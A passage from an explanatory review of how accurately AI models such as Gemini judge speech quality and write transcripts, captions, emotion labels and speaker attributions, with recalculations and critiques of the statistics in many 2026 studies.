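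The team blames the wording of the rubrics for the poor results on overall fidelity and speaking rate, and recommends rewriting them before using either score. The speech clarity rubric seems to need rewriting too, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with human ratings. It might also help to have people rate calls that vary more in quality. The team also rescored every recording with two newer Gemini models, one of which gave much lower scores.

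### The clipping test

The damaged recordings give more useful evidence because Sayyad and colleagues knew what was wrong with them. One kind of damage was clipping, which cuts off the peaks of a sound wave and makes speech harsh. The team clipped the agent's voice at 85% of its peak and checked whether each score fell at least one point below the undamaged version's score.

People's average score for audio clarity fell that far on all eight clipped recordings, while Gemini's did so on none. Gemini instead lowered its score for rhythm and intonation on four of the eight and for overall fidelity on four, while people lowered neither. With background noise, Gemini and people both marked down audio clarity on every recording, but only people also marked down the pronunciation of names and numbers, which they did on all eight.

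The team suggests that Gemini detects the same distortion but lowers its score under a different heading. That is plausible for clipping, but a drop was easier to register for Gemini than for people. Gemini's single score only had to fall by one point, though on overall fidelity the smallest possible drop was two. For people, the average of three scores had to fall by a full point, so a slight fault noticed by only one rater would not count. Gemini's answers also involved some random sampling. The paper supports Gemini's consistency with an argument about how automated judges work, but does not measure how much its score for an unchanged recording varies. Some of the four-in-eight drops could therefore be noise. The zero in eight on audio clarity is harder to attribute to noise or to the easier threshold.

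The paper also reports that Gemini is at least as sensitive as people in 45 of 48 combinations of damage and dimension. With only seven or eight recordings in each, 41 of those combinations show no detectable difference. Only two differences remain significant in a test that accounts for both judges having scored the same recordings. These are clipping on audio clarity and noise on pronunciation, and people did better in both. For clipping, the team sensibly proposes a lightweight signal-processing check that sends affected calls to a person.

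### How many people is a judge worth?

Other studies find much higher correlations, especially when the recordings differ more. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four speech models read sentences in a given style, for example with a sob or with stress on one word. Four people and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the 80 recordings from 1 to 5. Gemini's average Pearson correlation with each person was 0.640, and the people's average correlation with one another was 0.596. For the style of role-played dialogues, Gemini's correlation with people was 0.319 and the people's with one another was 0.253. The correlation between OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and people was 0.355 for the sentences and 0.305 for the dialogues.

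It is tempting to conclude that Gemini judges style better than people do. But Gemini's score combined five responses, while each person rated a recording once. Combining answers removes random error, and it would help people too. If every pair of people has correlation r, the average score of k people should correlate with one further person's at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If two people's ratings correlate at r = 0.596, the average of three people should correlate with a fourth at about 0.70, which is higher than Gemini's 0.640. By this formula, which treats the human raters as equally good, Gemini agrees with a person about as well as the average of one and a half people would on reading style, and of about two on role-play. That is a strong result for such a low-cost judge, but a small panel would still do better. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the panel's average grades had a reliability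 of 0.802, compared with an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grades.

The same allowance applies to the gibberish study, where Gemini's kappa of 0.80 against the majority of eight listeners looks slightly better than the average kappa of 0.76 between pairs of listeners. A majority vote is steadier than any one listener's judgments, so a fairer comparison would measure each listener against the majority of the other seven.

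Correlation also doesn't measure whether a model's scores are higher or lower than people's. In Chiang and colleagues' role-play test, Gemini's average style score was between 0.6 and 1.0 points above people's for every speech model and for recordings of real actors. Gemini judged 1% of the dialogues by the speech model Step-Audio likely to be human, while people judged 25% likely to be. For GPT-4o-mini-audio, the figures were 64% for Gemini and 43% for people. Adding a constant to Gemini's figures could not correct both errors, because one is too low and the other too high. The study supports using Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell good speech models from bad ones, but Chiang and colleagues caution against using it to rank several bad ones.

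### When there is no human baseline

Many validation studies give no figure for agreement between people, so a reader can't tell whether low agreement reflects a poor judge or a hard task. In the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether synthetic speech contained a laugh, a breath or a whisper where the script asked for one. On 200 clips, Gemini agreed with professional annotators 76.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. These figures imply about 55% agreement by chance, so Gemini's result was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It is unknown whether a second team of annotators would have agreed with the first more often than Gemini did.

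For scores from 1 to 5, Liao and colleagues report Pearson correlations of 0.55 for naturalness and 0.42 for expressiveness. They also report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the gap between two scores, of 0.36 for naturalness and 0.47 for expressiveness. The two expressiveness figures cannot both be right if they were calculated from the same scores. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises everything that lowers a correlation, as well as any offset between the two sets of scores, so it cannot exceed a positive Pearson correlation. The team may have swapped the two kappas or processed the scores differently for each measure.

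The report recommends Gemini for preliminary screening and relative comparisons, which seems about right. In English, the new Fish Audio model produced the requested sound 88.1% of the time and its predecessor 62.6%. A moderately accurate judge is probably good enough to establish a gap that large. In Chinese, the figures were 98.4% and 94.2%. A judge that disagrees with people on nearly one event in four could produce a gap that small by scoring one voice slightly more leniently.

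Generous scoring can also raise agreement. In *DRAMA-Eval*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare synthetic drama scenes with the original recordings and either choose one or declare a tie. Agreement with individual people ranged from 65% to 73% across six dimensions. However, this measure gives half a point when one side declares a tie and the other does not, so a judge that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Agreement with the most common human answer was higher, at 66% to 82%, but this measure leaves out cases in which no two people gave the same answer, which are probably among the hardest.

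### Good on one benchmark, consistent on every run

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested whether a developer can avoid all this work by choosing a judge that has done well elsewhere. They collected about 541,000 judgments of text from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answers people prefer, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

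The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of the movement is noise, because all 21 judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. The larger changes seem to reflect different abilities. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level at predicting preferences, with kappas of 0.457 and 0.465, but on correctness GPT-5.4 reached 0.606 and Llama only 0.283. A developer could not infer much from either result about how well a model judges speech.

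Norman and colleagues also stress that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute this to chance, but chance alone does not account for so large a gap. If three verdicts are equally likely, chance agreement is one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but the paper reports 0.511. This is probably because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. Correcting for chance is still good practice, but both figures should come from the same items.

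Their most useful finding is that a highly repeatable judge can still change its verdict when the two answers are swapped. They gave judges the same pairs several times and measured how well each agreed with itself. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 across repeated runs, the second highest of all, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 12.2% of pairs. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, changed on 18.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, at 0.977, and changed on only 3.5%. These tests used written answers, with the models' reasoning turned off or kept short, so the exact rates may not carry over to audio. But a preference for whichever answer comes first is a systematic error, so repeating the request in the same order cannot reveal it.

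## How often are generated transcripts, captions and emotion labels wrong?

Annotator models write free text, whereas judges choose among a few verdicts that researchers can compare with people's choices. To measure how often free text is wrong, researchers must first decide what counts as one error, and they have done this in very different ways.

### Transcripts

For transcripts, the usual measure is word error rate (WER). Software lines up the transcript with a reference and counts the words that the transcript substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I). It then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

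WER = (S + D + I) / N

The hallway clip contains nine words. A transcript with "block" for "lock" has a WER of 1/9, or 11%, and one that leaves out the man's answer has a WER of 4/9, or 44%. In a 400-word conversation, losing the same answer adds only one percentage point. A WER of 5% can therefore mean scattered misheard words or several missing replies. If a clip has music and no talking, N is zero and WER is undefined, so it can't measure the error when a model invents a line of dialogue.

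A decent word error rate (WER) can hide omissions that matter to users. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), who work at the spoken-English practice company Stimuler, report that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had a WER of 9.63% on Indian speakers but kept only 1.63% of their "um"s and "uh"s. Learners need to see these to judge their own fluency.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference transcripts for that test. Husain and colleagues had looked at recordings on which models and professional annotators disagreed, and found Gemini's version closer to what the speaker meant. The difference was clearest for local foods, bands and other names that the annotators did not know. This advantage is plausible, since training data drawn from a large part of the web probably includes more Indonesian dishes than any one annotator knows.

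However, the evidence for preferring Gemini is thin. The paper does not report how many disagreements there were or whether the people inspecting them knew which transcript was Gemini's. A human annotator checked 250 utterances each from India, Indonesia and Latin America, and the paper reports "high agreement" without a figure. If the professionals made mistakes because they didn't recognize some names, the checker needed to know those names, but the paper does not describe the checker's background. "Closer to the intended speech" is also ambiguous. If a learner says "I go there yesterday", a transcript that reads "I went there yesterday" conveys the intended meaning but changes what the learner said.

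Using Gemini as the reference also means that the other systems' error rates measure how much they differ from Gemini, which can be more or less than their true error. On Indian speakers, the team's own small model differed from Gemini's transcripts by 5.95%. If Gemini's true WER was 5%, the small model's could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, depending on how many mistakes the two shared. They probably shared some, because the small model had learned from other Gemini transcripts. The commercial recogniser Universal-3-Pro differed from Gemini by 7.22%, and the small model may have scored better partly because it had learned to transcribe like Gemini.

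Husain and colleagues also sort transcription errors into six kinds, with separate categories for invented content and missing words. Developers who buy transcripts from Gemini need such a breakdown, but this one compares other systems with Gemini, so it gives no rate of invented or missing speech for Gemini itself. The evidence on Gemini's own omissions and inventions is mostly anecdotal. For example, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro left out a line of Mandarin from DiaDem's hospital scene. *AVCap* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a WER of 4.7% for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, but on only 50 recordings.

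### Captions: omission and hallucination

A caption of the hallway clip can leave out the man's answer (an omission) or report a barking dog that is not there (a hallucination). These errors need separate counts because a captioner can reduce either one by making more of the other.

The AVCap project trained captioning models on 60,000 videos with model-written captions. Wu and colleagues compare these models with others on the test set of video-SALMONN-2, an earlier audiovisual captioner. GPT-4.1 judges which events each caption misses or hallucinates. Most of the other models' figures come from the AVoCaDO paper.

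| Captioner | Missed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.1% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3% | 13.9% |
| AVoCaDO (7B) | 21.1% | 16.2% |
| AVCap-30B | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 41.7% | 15.4% |
| HumanOmniV2 (7B) | 49.2% | 12.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro misses the fewest events, but its hallucination rate is unremarkable. HumanOmniV2 hallucinates slightly less but misses almost half of events. A developer who compared only hallucination rates would choose HumanOmniV2 over Gemini and get captions with large gaps.

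*AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tension in descriptions of sound alone. In its tests, 13 models from Google and OpenAI described 1,000 clips of speech, music and everyday noises. GPT-4.1 then compared each description with human-written captions and gave scores from 0 to 10, with a higher hallucination score meaning less invention. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.39 for completeness and 5.42 for avoiding hallucination, while GPT-4o-audio scored 5.12 and 6.30. GPT-4o-mini-audio had the best score for avoiding hallucination, 7.90, because its descriptions were brief and generic, but it scored only 1.41 for completeness.

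Qiu and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to its detailed descriptions, since longer descriptions have more chances to be wrong. That is probably part of the reason, but their judge also receives only text and is prompted to penalise anything the reference captions do not support. If Gemini correctly mentions a distant car that the human captioner left out, the car counts as a hallucination. The scores therefore overstate how much models that write longer descriptions hallucinate, and measuring the size of this error would require listening to the clips.

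### What counts as one error?

Two other projects had people check captions directly. Wu and colleagues had annotators audit 1,000 of AVCap's training captions, which Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had written. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) asked two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, to mark errors in film descriptions for blind viewers. The describers didn't know who or what had written each description. The results look very inconsistent with those of the other studies, mostly because each study counts something different.

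| Source | Captioner | Who checked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, video-SALMONN-2 test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Events missed or hallucinated | 18.1% and 13.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, audit | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | People | Captions with any hallucination | Under 4% |
| Wu and colleagues, AVCap-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Marks on 20 questions per video | 50.6 out of 100 |
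| Qiu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Freedom from hallucination, 0 to 10 | 5.42 |
| Rios and colleagues | A pipeline using GPT-4o | One professional per language | Errors of 24 kinds per description | 2.6 (Italian), 1.1 (German) |

The audit figure of under 4% is far lower than Gemini's 13.3%, but it is a share of whole captions, which average 416 words. Suppose a caption that long makes 40 separate claims, and false claims occur at random. Then 96% of captions would contain no false claims only if no more than about one claim in 1,000 were false. If one claim in ten were false, more than 98% of captions would contain at least one false claim.

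A rate of one in 1,000 is hard to believe, because two models closely related to the annotator, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct and Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, hallucinated at rates of 13.6% and 16.6% on the video-SALMONN-2 test. AVCap's pipeline describes sound and picture separately and then filters the captions, which should remove some errors. But the filter is the same model as the annotator, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, and its prompt for checking sound recommends "a relatively positive scoring". It seems more likely that people comparing 416 words with a video noticed only the obvious mistakes.

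Short captions have an advantage in an audit of hallucinations because they make fewer claims. If 1% of claims are false, a caption with two claims has about a 2% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 33% chance. Short captions also leave out nearly everything, but the audit does not count omissions. For *LAION-BVD*, an open dataset of web video, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B describe 55 million clips in at most 20 words each. Another open model, Audio Flamingo 3, described the sound of 10 million clips in at most ten words each. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that brevity limits how much the captions convey and that the captioners may introduce systematic errors.

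The level of detail in the reference matters just as much for omissions. On AVCap's own benchmark, a Qwen model writes 20 questions from a long, human-checked caption, then tries to answer them using only the caption under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions earn about half the marks, although the model misses fewer than a fifth of the events on the other test. A caption loses marks whether it omits the colour of a coat or gets it wrong, so the score does not separate the two errors.

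In the film study, human-written descriptions had an average of 0.4 errors in Italian and 0.1 in German, and the GPT-4o pipeline made more than six times as many in both languages. This comparison is more reliable than the one between languages, because each language had only one annotator and the higher Italian counts may just reflect a stricter one. Misidentified characters and wrong actions lowered the annotators' quality ratings most, and missing on-screen text lowered them least. An error count that gives missing text and a wrong action equal weight would therefore be a poor guide to quality, even for models newer than GPT-4o, which is long out of date.

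### When the picture contradicts the sound

Models hallucinate some sounds because the picture suggests them. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a street scene with a car and a woman walking a dog. The car and the dog are silent, and the only sound is an ambulance siren off-screen. Models often describe engine noise and barking but omit the siren.

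Selvakumar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small open model, on 250 ordinary video clips and 250 whose soundtracks they had replaced with others. They prompted the model to describe the visuals and sound in each clip, and another Qwen model scored how faithfully each caption described the sound. The average score was 60% for the ordinary clips and 23% for the altered ones.

The model had registered many of the sounds. It processes tokens in a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention controls how much each token draws on the others. In the first few layers, 40–50% of the attention from the caption's words went to the sound. That share then fell to almost nothing, while the share going to the picture rose to 20–40% in the deeper layers. Selvakumar and colleagues then converted the model's internal state at each sound token into the nearest word in its vocabulary.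 The resulting words, some of them in Chinese, included "keyboard" and "horse" and captured 61.4% of the sounds in the reference captions.

The contrast between 61.4% and 23% is somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure is calculated by crediting any correct word among many, with no penalty for wrong ones. A second experiment is more convincing. The model described the altered soundtracks better when the researchers blocked the caption's words from attending to the picture in the deeper layers, so the picture had been suppressing information the model already had. On ordinary clips, blocking attention to the sound did not make the model describe it less well, because the model could infer the sound from the picture.

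A model can therefore score well on audio in a test of ordinary clips while mostly guessing from the picture. Labels for off-screen sounds, such as the man's answer in the hallway, are most at risk of error. How strongly Gemini relies on the picture over the soundtrack is uncertain, because these experiments cover open models and customers cannot inspect Gemini's layers in the same way. Captioning the frames and soundtrack separately, as AVoCaDO does, is a sensible precaution in any case.

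### Emotion labels

Emotion labels are harder to check than words or events because two people can reasonably describe the mood of the same voice differently. In *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Dietrich (2026) gave Gemini all 535 recordings in EMO-DB, a German collection from 1999 in which ten actors speak the same ten sentences in seven moods. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Flash for its other experiment but does not specify the version for this one. Dietrich mapped Gemini's free-form answers onto the seven categories, for example by counting "annoyance" as anger. Only 30.1% matched the actors' intended emotions, although Gemini's average stated confidence was 0.82.

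| Intended emotion | Average confidence | Matched | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.86 | 29.1% | 127 |
| Neutral | 0.83 | 65.8% | 79 |
| Happiness | 0.83 | 29.6% | 71 |
| Boredom | 0.81 | 12.3% | 81 |
| Disgust | 0.81 | 0.0% | 46 |
| Sadness | 0.80 | 35.5% | 62 |
| Fear | 0.77 | 27.5% | 69 |

Always answering "anger" would have matched 23.7%, so Gemini did only a little better than a constant label.

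Part of the failure comes from the categories. Gemini labelled the disgust recordings as annoyance, contempt or resignation, and another researcher might have accepted contempt. But counting every disgust recording as correct would raise the total only to 38.7%. The boredom errors look more like real mistakes, since Gemini usually labelled those recordings neutral or factual, while Dietrich found boredom easy to recognise by ear. Counting the boredom recordings as correct too would still leave 48% of all recordings mismatched.

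The EMO-DB recordings do seem to contain audible signs of disgust, although Dietrich suggests that disgust cannot be distinguished by sound without seeing the speaker's face. Dietrich cites a result in which WavLM Large, a speech model adapted to recognise emotions, reached 92.67% accuracy on EMO-DB. A model that got every disgust recording wrong could reach at most 91.4% on the full set. Dietrich notes that the repeated sentences make such tests easier for trained models, because they can learn how each sentence sounds in each mood.

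Giving Gemini the seven options would help distinguish unusual word choice from misinterpretation of the audio. Dietrich deliberately avoided this because annotators given a fixed list tend to choose from it even when nothing fits. That is a good reason to collect open-ended labels as well, but a developer who needs seven categories should test the annotator model with those categories.

The confidence figures are a problem under either explanation. Gemini writes its confidence as a number in its answer, and that number need not match how often it is right. Its confidence was higher for anger than for neutral speech, though its neutral labels matched the official ones more than twice as often. A developer who kept only the most confident labels could therefore keep wrong answers about anger and discard right ones about neutral speech. Averages for each emotion cannot show whether confidence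 is more useful within a category. High confidence that a voice sounds annoyed may also be justified when the official label is disgust, but a developer who needs the official label cannot rely on it.

Gemini can do better when the words express the emotion. In a speech to the German parliament, a politician said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"). A purely acoustic model, emotion2vec, classified the line as happy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the transcript as well as the recording, recognised strong disapproval. Across the speech, Gemini's ratings of how positive or negative each line was had a rank correlation of 0.664 with separate ratings of the line's emotional appeal. However, language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, also produced those separate ratings, so the correlation is weak evidence that people would agree with Gemini's ratings.

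### Right once and right every time

All these rates are averages over a sample, so they don't show whether a model would be right again on the same clip or a slightly different one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *Humanity’s First Exam*. Their benchmark, which Google published on 24 November, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three close variants.

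The usual score, pass@1, is the chance of a right answer on a single try. Two other measures use several tries. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the tries are independent, then over four tries:

pass@4 (right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

pass⁴ (right every time) = p⁴

A model with a 90% chance of success on each of four independent tries has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) and a 65.6% chance of succeeding every time (pass⁴). Kelly and colleagues also apply the two measures to whole families of variants, which tests whether a model handles the variants consistently. The five best of 18 models scored 96–98% on a single try, and all five succeeded at least once in every family. They averaged 85.8% for consistency across repeats and variants. The best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest models did far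 worse.

The stricter measure is the relevant one for labelling, because an annotator model usually labels each clip only once, and there is no answer key to show which of four attempts was right. Longer labels are also more likely to contain an error. If an annotator gets each line of dialogue right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will produce a fully correct transcript of a 20-line scene only 54% of the time. Inconsistent errors also lead to nearly identical scenes having different labels.

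A developer cannot tell from average accuracy which kind of inconsistency to expect. A model that has a 97% chance of being right on every question will answer 88.5% of questions correctly four times in a row. A model that always gets 97 questions in 100 right and always fails the other three has the same average accuracy, but it will answer 97% of questions correctly all four times. Repeating the questions would expose the first model's errors but not the second's, though asking close variants might expose those too.

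The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also uses only text and still images, not sound or video. The results still give reason for caution about captioning, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

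## Can the models tell who is speaking, and when?

A training label for dialogue usually needs to include who speaks each line as well as the words, and often when the line starts and ends. Gemini models have improved at this since 2025 but remain far behind people. Even when given the correct words, a recent model attributes roughly one line in five to the wrong person in short clips from films and social media.

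### Measuring who and when

Speech researchers mostly use two error rates. Diarization error rate (DER) counts time:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech time

Missed speech is time when somebody talks but the transcript shows no speech. False alarms are the opposite, and speaker confusion is time credited to the wrong speaker.

*VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common version of speaker-attributed word error rate, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate). Software joins each speaker's words into one text, tries every way of pairing the transcript's speakers with the real ones, and reports the lowest overall word error rate.

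Suppose the woman's question in the hallway clip takes 1.2 seconds and the man's answer takes 0.8 seconds. The table shows three faulty transcripts that all have the right words. It includes REF, the DiaDem project's speaker score, where higher is better.

| Fault | WER | cpWER | DER | REF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines go to the woman | 0% | 89% | 40% | 50 |
| The man's line is 0.3 seconds late | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100 |
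| Each line goes to the other person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the top row, every word is right, but half the lines have the wrong speaker. The woman gets nine words instead of five, which counts as four insertions, and the man gets none instead of four, which counts as four deletions, for a total of eight errors in nine words. Because cpWER counts every misattributed word twice, a score of 20% can come from giving one word in ten to the wrong person.

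cpWER ignores timing, whereas DER is severe about it. When the man's line is late, the transcript misses the first 0.3 seconds of his answer and adds 0.3 seconds of speech after he has stopped, so a small delay costs 30%. Many researchers soften this by ignoring a short margin around each boundary.

Both error rates are calculated using whichever pairing of speakers fits best, so neither counts a complete swap as an error. That is fair for a meeting transcript with labels such as "Speaker 1", but a caption that attributes the question to "the man in the grey coat" could identify the wrong person without raising either rate, so captioning projects need a score like REF.

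*MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates attribution errors from word-recognition errors by subtracting the ordinary error rate from the speaker-attributed one. The difference is a useful but imperfect measure of attribution errors. It was −2.7 points for the report's own model on a set of Mandarin meetings, and attribution errors cannot make it negative. The likely reason is overlapping speech. When two people talk at once, the ordinary error rate depends on the order in which the transcript lists their words, while the speaker-attributed rate compares each person's words separately. The difference therefore tends to understate attribution errors in conversations with many interruptions.

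### How much of the problem is hearing?

On DiaDemBench, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.6 for speakers (REF) and 74.8 for words (ASR). Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.1 and 71.0, while people scored 97.9 and 97.1.

REF gives credit only on matched lines, so the score falls when a model omits or badly garbles a line as well as when it names the wrong speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 63.6 therefore doesn't mean that it named the wrong speaker for more than a third of the lines.

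The two scores share a denominator, which makes it possible to estimate attribution alone. Suppose that, after joining, a caption has M lines and the reference has N. Of these, m pairs match, with an average similarity of s, and c of the matched pairs have the right speaker. Then

REF = 2c / (M + N) and ASR = 2ms / (M + N)

and dividing one by the other gives

c / m = s × REF / ASR

Similarity cannot exceed 1, so REF divided by ASR is an upper limit on the share of matched lines with the right speaker. This limit is close to the true share when the wording is nearly exact. The published scores are averages over many clips, so the results below are approximate.

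| Clips | People, REF | Gemini 2.5 Pro, REF / ASR | Ratio | Gemini 3 Pro, REF / ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9 | 63.6 / 74.8 | 85% | 63.1 / 71.0 | 89% |
| One shot, one speaker | 98.7 | 62.3 / 71.1 | 88% | 61.2 / 62.0 | 99% |
| One shot, two speakers | 98.1 | 59.4 / 66.7 | 89% | 56.6 / 61.1 | 93% |
| One shot, three or more speakers | 97.8 | 43.8 / 62.6 | 70% | 40.5 / 56.5 | 72% |
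| Several shots, three or more speakers | 98.1 | 67.8 / 80.3 | 84% | 68.5 / 76.8 | 89% |
| One shot, overlapping speech | 87.3 | 52.8 / 80.0 | 66% | 56.3 / 68.6 | 82% |

The two models are level on REF, but Gemini 3 Pro seems to be better at attributing lines to speakers and worse at transcribing them. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues noticed in sample cases when they chose Gemini 3 Pro to correct speaker attribution. In single-shot clips with one speaker, Gemini 3 Pro's REF is only 61.2, but it attributed almost every line it transcribed to the right person, so improving its speaker attribution would do little to raise that score.

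With three or more speakers in one continuous shot, REF falls to about 40 because fewer lines match and about three in ten of the matched lines have the wrong speaker. People score 97.8 on the same clips, so the clips contain enough evidence to attribute the lines. Overlapping speech is harder for people too, but their score of 87.3 is still over 30 points higher than either model's.

### What had changed by November 2026

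Ji, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DiaCap*, ran newer models on the same clips. They extended the benchmark by marking the start and end of every line by hand and using text-recognition software to find and blur the subtitles in 598 of the clips. When subtitles are visible, a model may get a high transcription score by reading them, without using much of the audio. The team also gave some models the correct transcript as one block of text, without speaker labels or line breaks.

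The paper's timestamp score, TIME, credits a matched line only if its start and end are both within 0.3 seconds of the reference. The paper's own models are DiaCap, which takes its words from a separate speech recogniser, and DiaCap-E2E, which transcribes the speech itself.

| Model | REF / ASR, subtitles visible | REF / ASR, subtitles blurred | TIME, blurred | REF, given the words | TIME, given the words |
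|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 / 80.6 | 69.2 / 76.6 | 23.5 | 80.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a speech aligner | 71.3 / 80.6 | 69.2 / 76.6 | 72.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.6 / 81.9 | 70.9 / 77.4 | 42.8 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| DiaCap | 71.9 / 79.0 | 71.7 / 79.0 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 88.8 |
| DiaCap-E2E | 73.0 / 82.1 | 71.6 / 79.6 | 76.6 | – | – |

Only the columns with visible subtitles can be compared with the January scores. In those columns, REF rose from 63.1 for Gemini 3 Pro to 71.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.6 for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google's current family. The first gain is probably smaller than it looks, because Ji and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to give every line with its speaker and times. In their test, the older open model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 54.1 for words and 30.9 for speakers, up from 37.1 and 26.1 in January. If both teams used the same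 version, the change in procedure alone raised its scores by up to 17 points. DiaDem, which both teams ran with its own prompt, scored almost the same each time.

The improvement also seems to be mostly in transcription. Dividing REF by ASR gives about 89% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 90% for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models match more lines, so they have more chances to get credit for the speaker, but they are not clearly better at attributing the lines they match.

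Supplying the correct words is a more direct test. Gemini 4 Argon's REF with blurred subtitles then rises by 10 points to 80.9, so almost one line in five still has the wrong speaker. The model was right on 90% of the lines it transcribed unaided, so the lines it needed help with are presumably harder. If its accuracy on the other lines stayed the same, it attributed only about half of these harder ones correctly. A murmur from somebody off-screen is hard both to transcribe and to attribute, so a better transcript cannot fix every attribution error.

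Subtitles improved Gemini 4 Argon's results by 4.4 points for transcribing words and 2.6 points for identifying speakers. The speaker gain disappeared when the model received the correct transcript, which suggests that subtitles help it recognize the words rather than match them to speakers. Developers who test an annotator model on subtitled films should therefore expect worse transcripts from footage without subtitles.

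### Fixing the timestamps

Timestamp accuracy changed most between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed few lines accurately, and Gemini 4 Argon's TIME score was nearly twice as high. Part of the difficulty may be that Gemini receives video with a time marker every second. A perfect listener who rounded every time to the nearest second would be within 0.3 seconds at one end of a line 60% of the time and at both ends 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Given the correct words, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3, slightly below that 36%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.1.

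A timing error of half a second matters little in a summary, but it can cut a whole word from a clip used to train a speech model. Timing errors can also cause a model to attribute speech to the wrong person. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a young man answers in Mandarin with a single syllable lasting 0.3 seconds, and a man in a grey suit carries on immediately. Gemini 4 Argon merged the answer into the second man's line, which erased the young man's turn and attributed his answer to the wrong speaker.

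Ji and colleagues found a simple way to fix the timestamps in their training labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed each clip, divided the speech into lines, described the speakers and assigned each line to a speaker. A speech aligner called TAC, which finds where given speech occurs in a recording, then adjusted the start and end of each line. TAC cannot identify speakers, but Gemini had already assigned them. On the benchmark, the adjustment raised TIME from 23.54 to 72.42 and did not change the other two scores.

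The team used the method to label training data, starting with about 1.25 million clips of 4 to 30 seconds. Smaller models counted the voices and faces in each clip and estimated whether the sound belonged to the picture. About a fifth of the clips failed this check because the sound was unrelated to the picture, as in a voice-over, or at least half a second out of sync. English and Mandarin made up about 70% of what remained, and only 16% of clips had three or more speakers, so the team favoured other languages and conversations with more speakers when choosing the final 225,000 clips. The team included 36,000 clips without speech, each with an empty label, to train the student model not to invent dialogue.

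People corrected about 2,900 clips, mostly ones with visually difficult scenes. The rest kept the speakers Gemini 3.1 Pro had assigned, since the aligner changes only the times. This is a good way to get precise timestamps, but a precisely timed label can still name the wrong speaker.

The two DiaCap models trained on this data identified speakers slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon when the subtitles were blurred, and slightly worse when they were visible. They led on timing by more than 30 points in both cases, partly because Ji and colleagues trained them specifically for this task.

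### Why lines go to the wrong person

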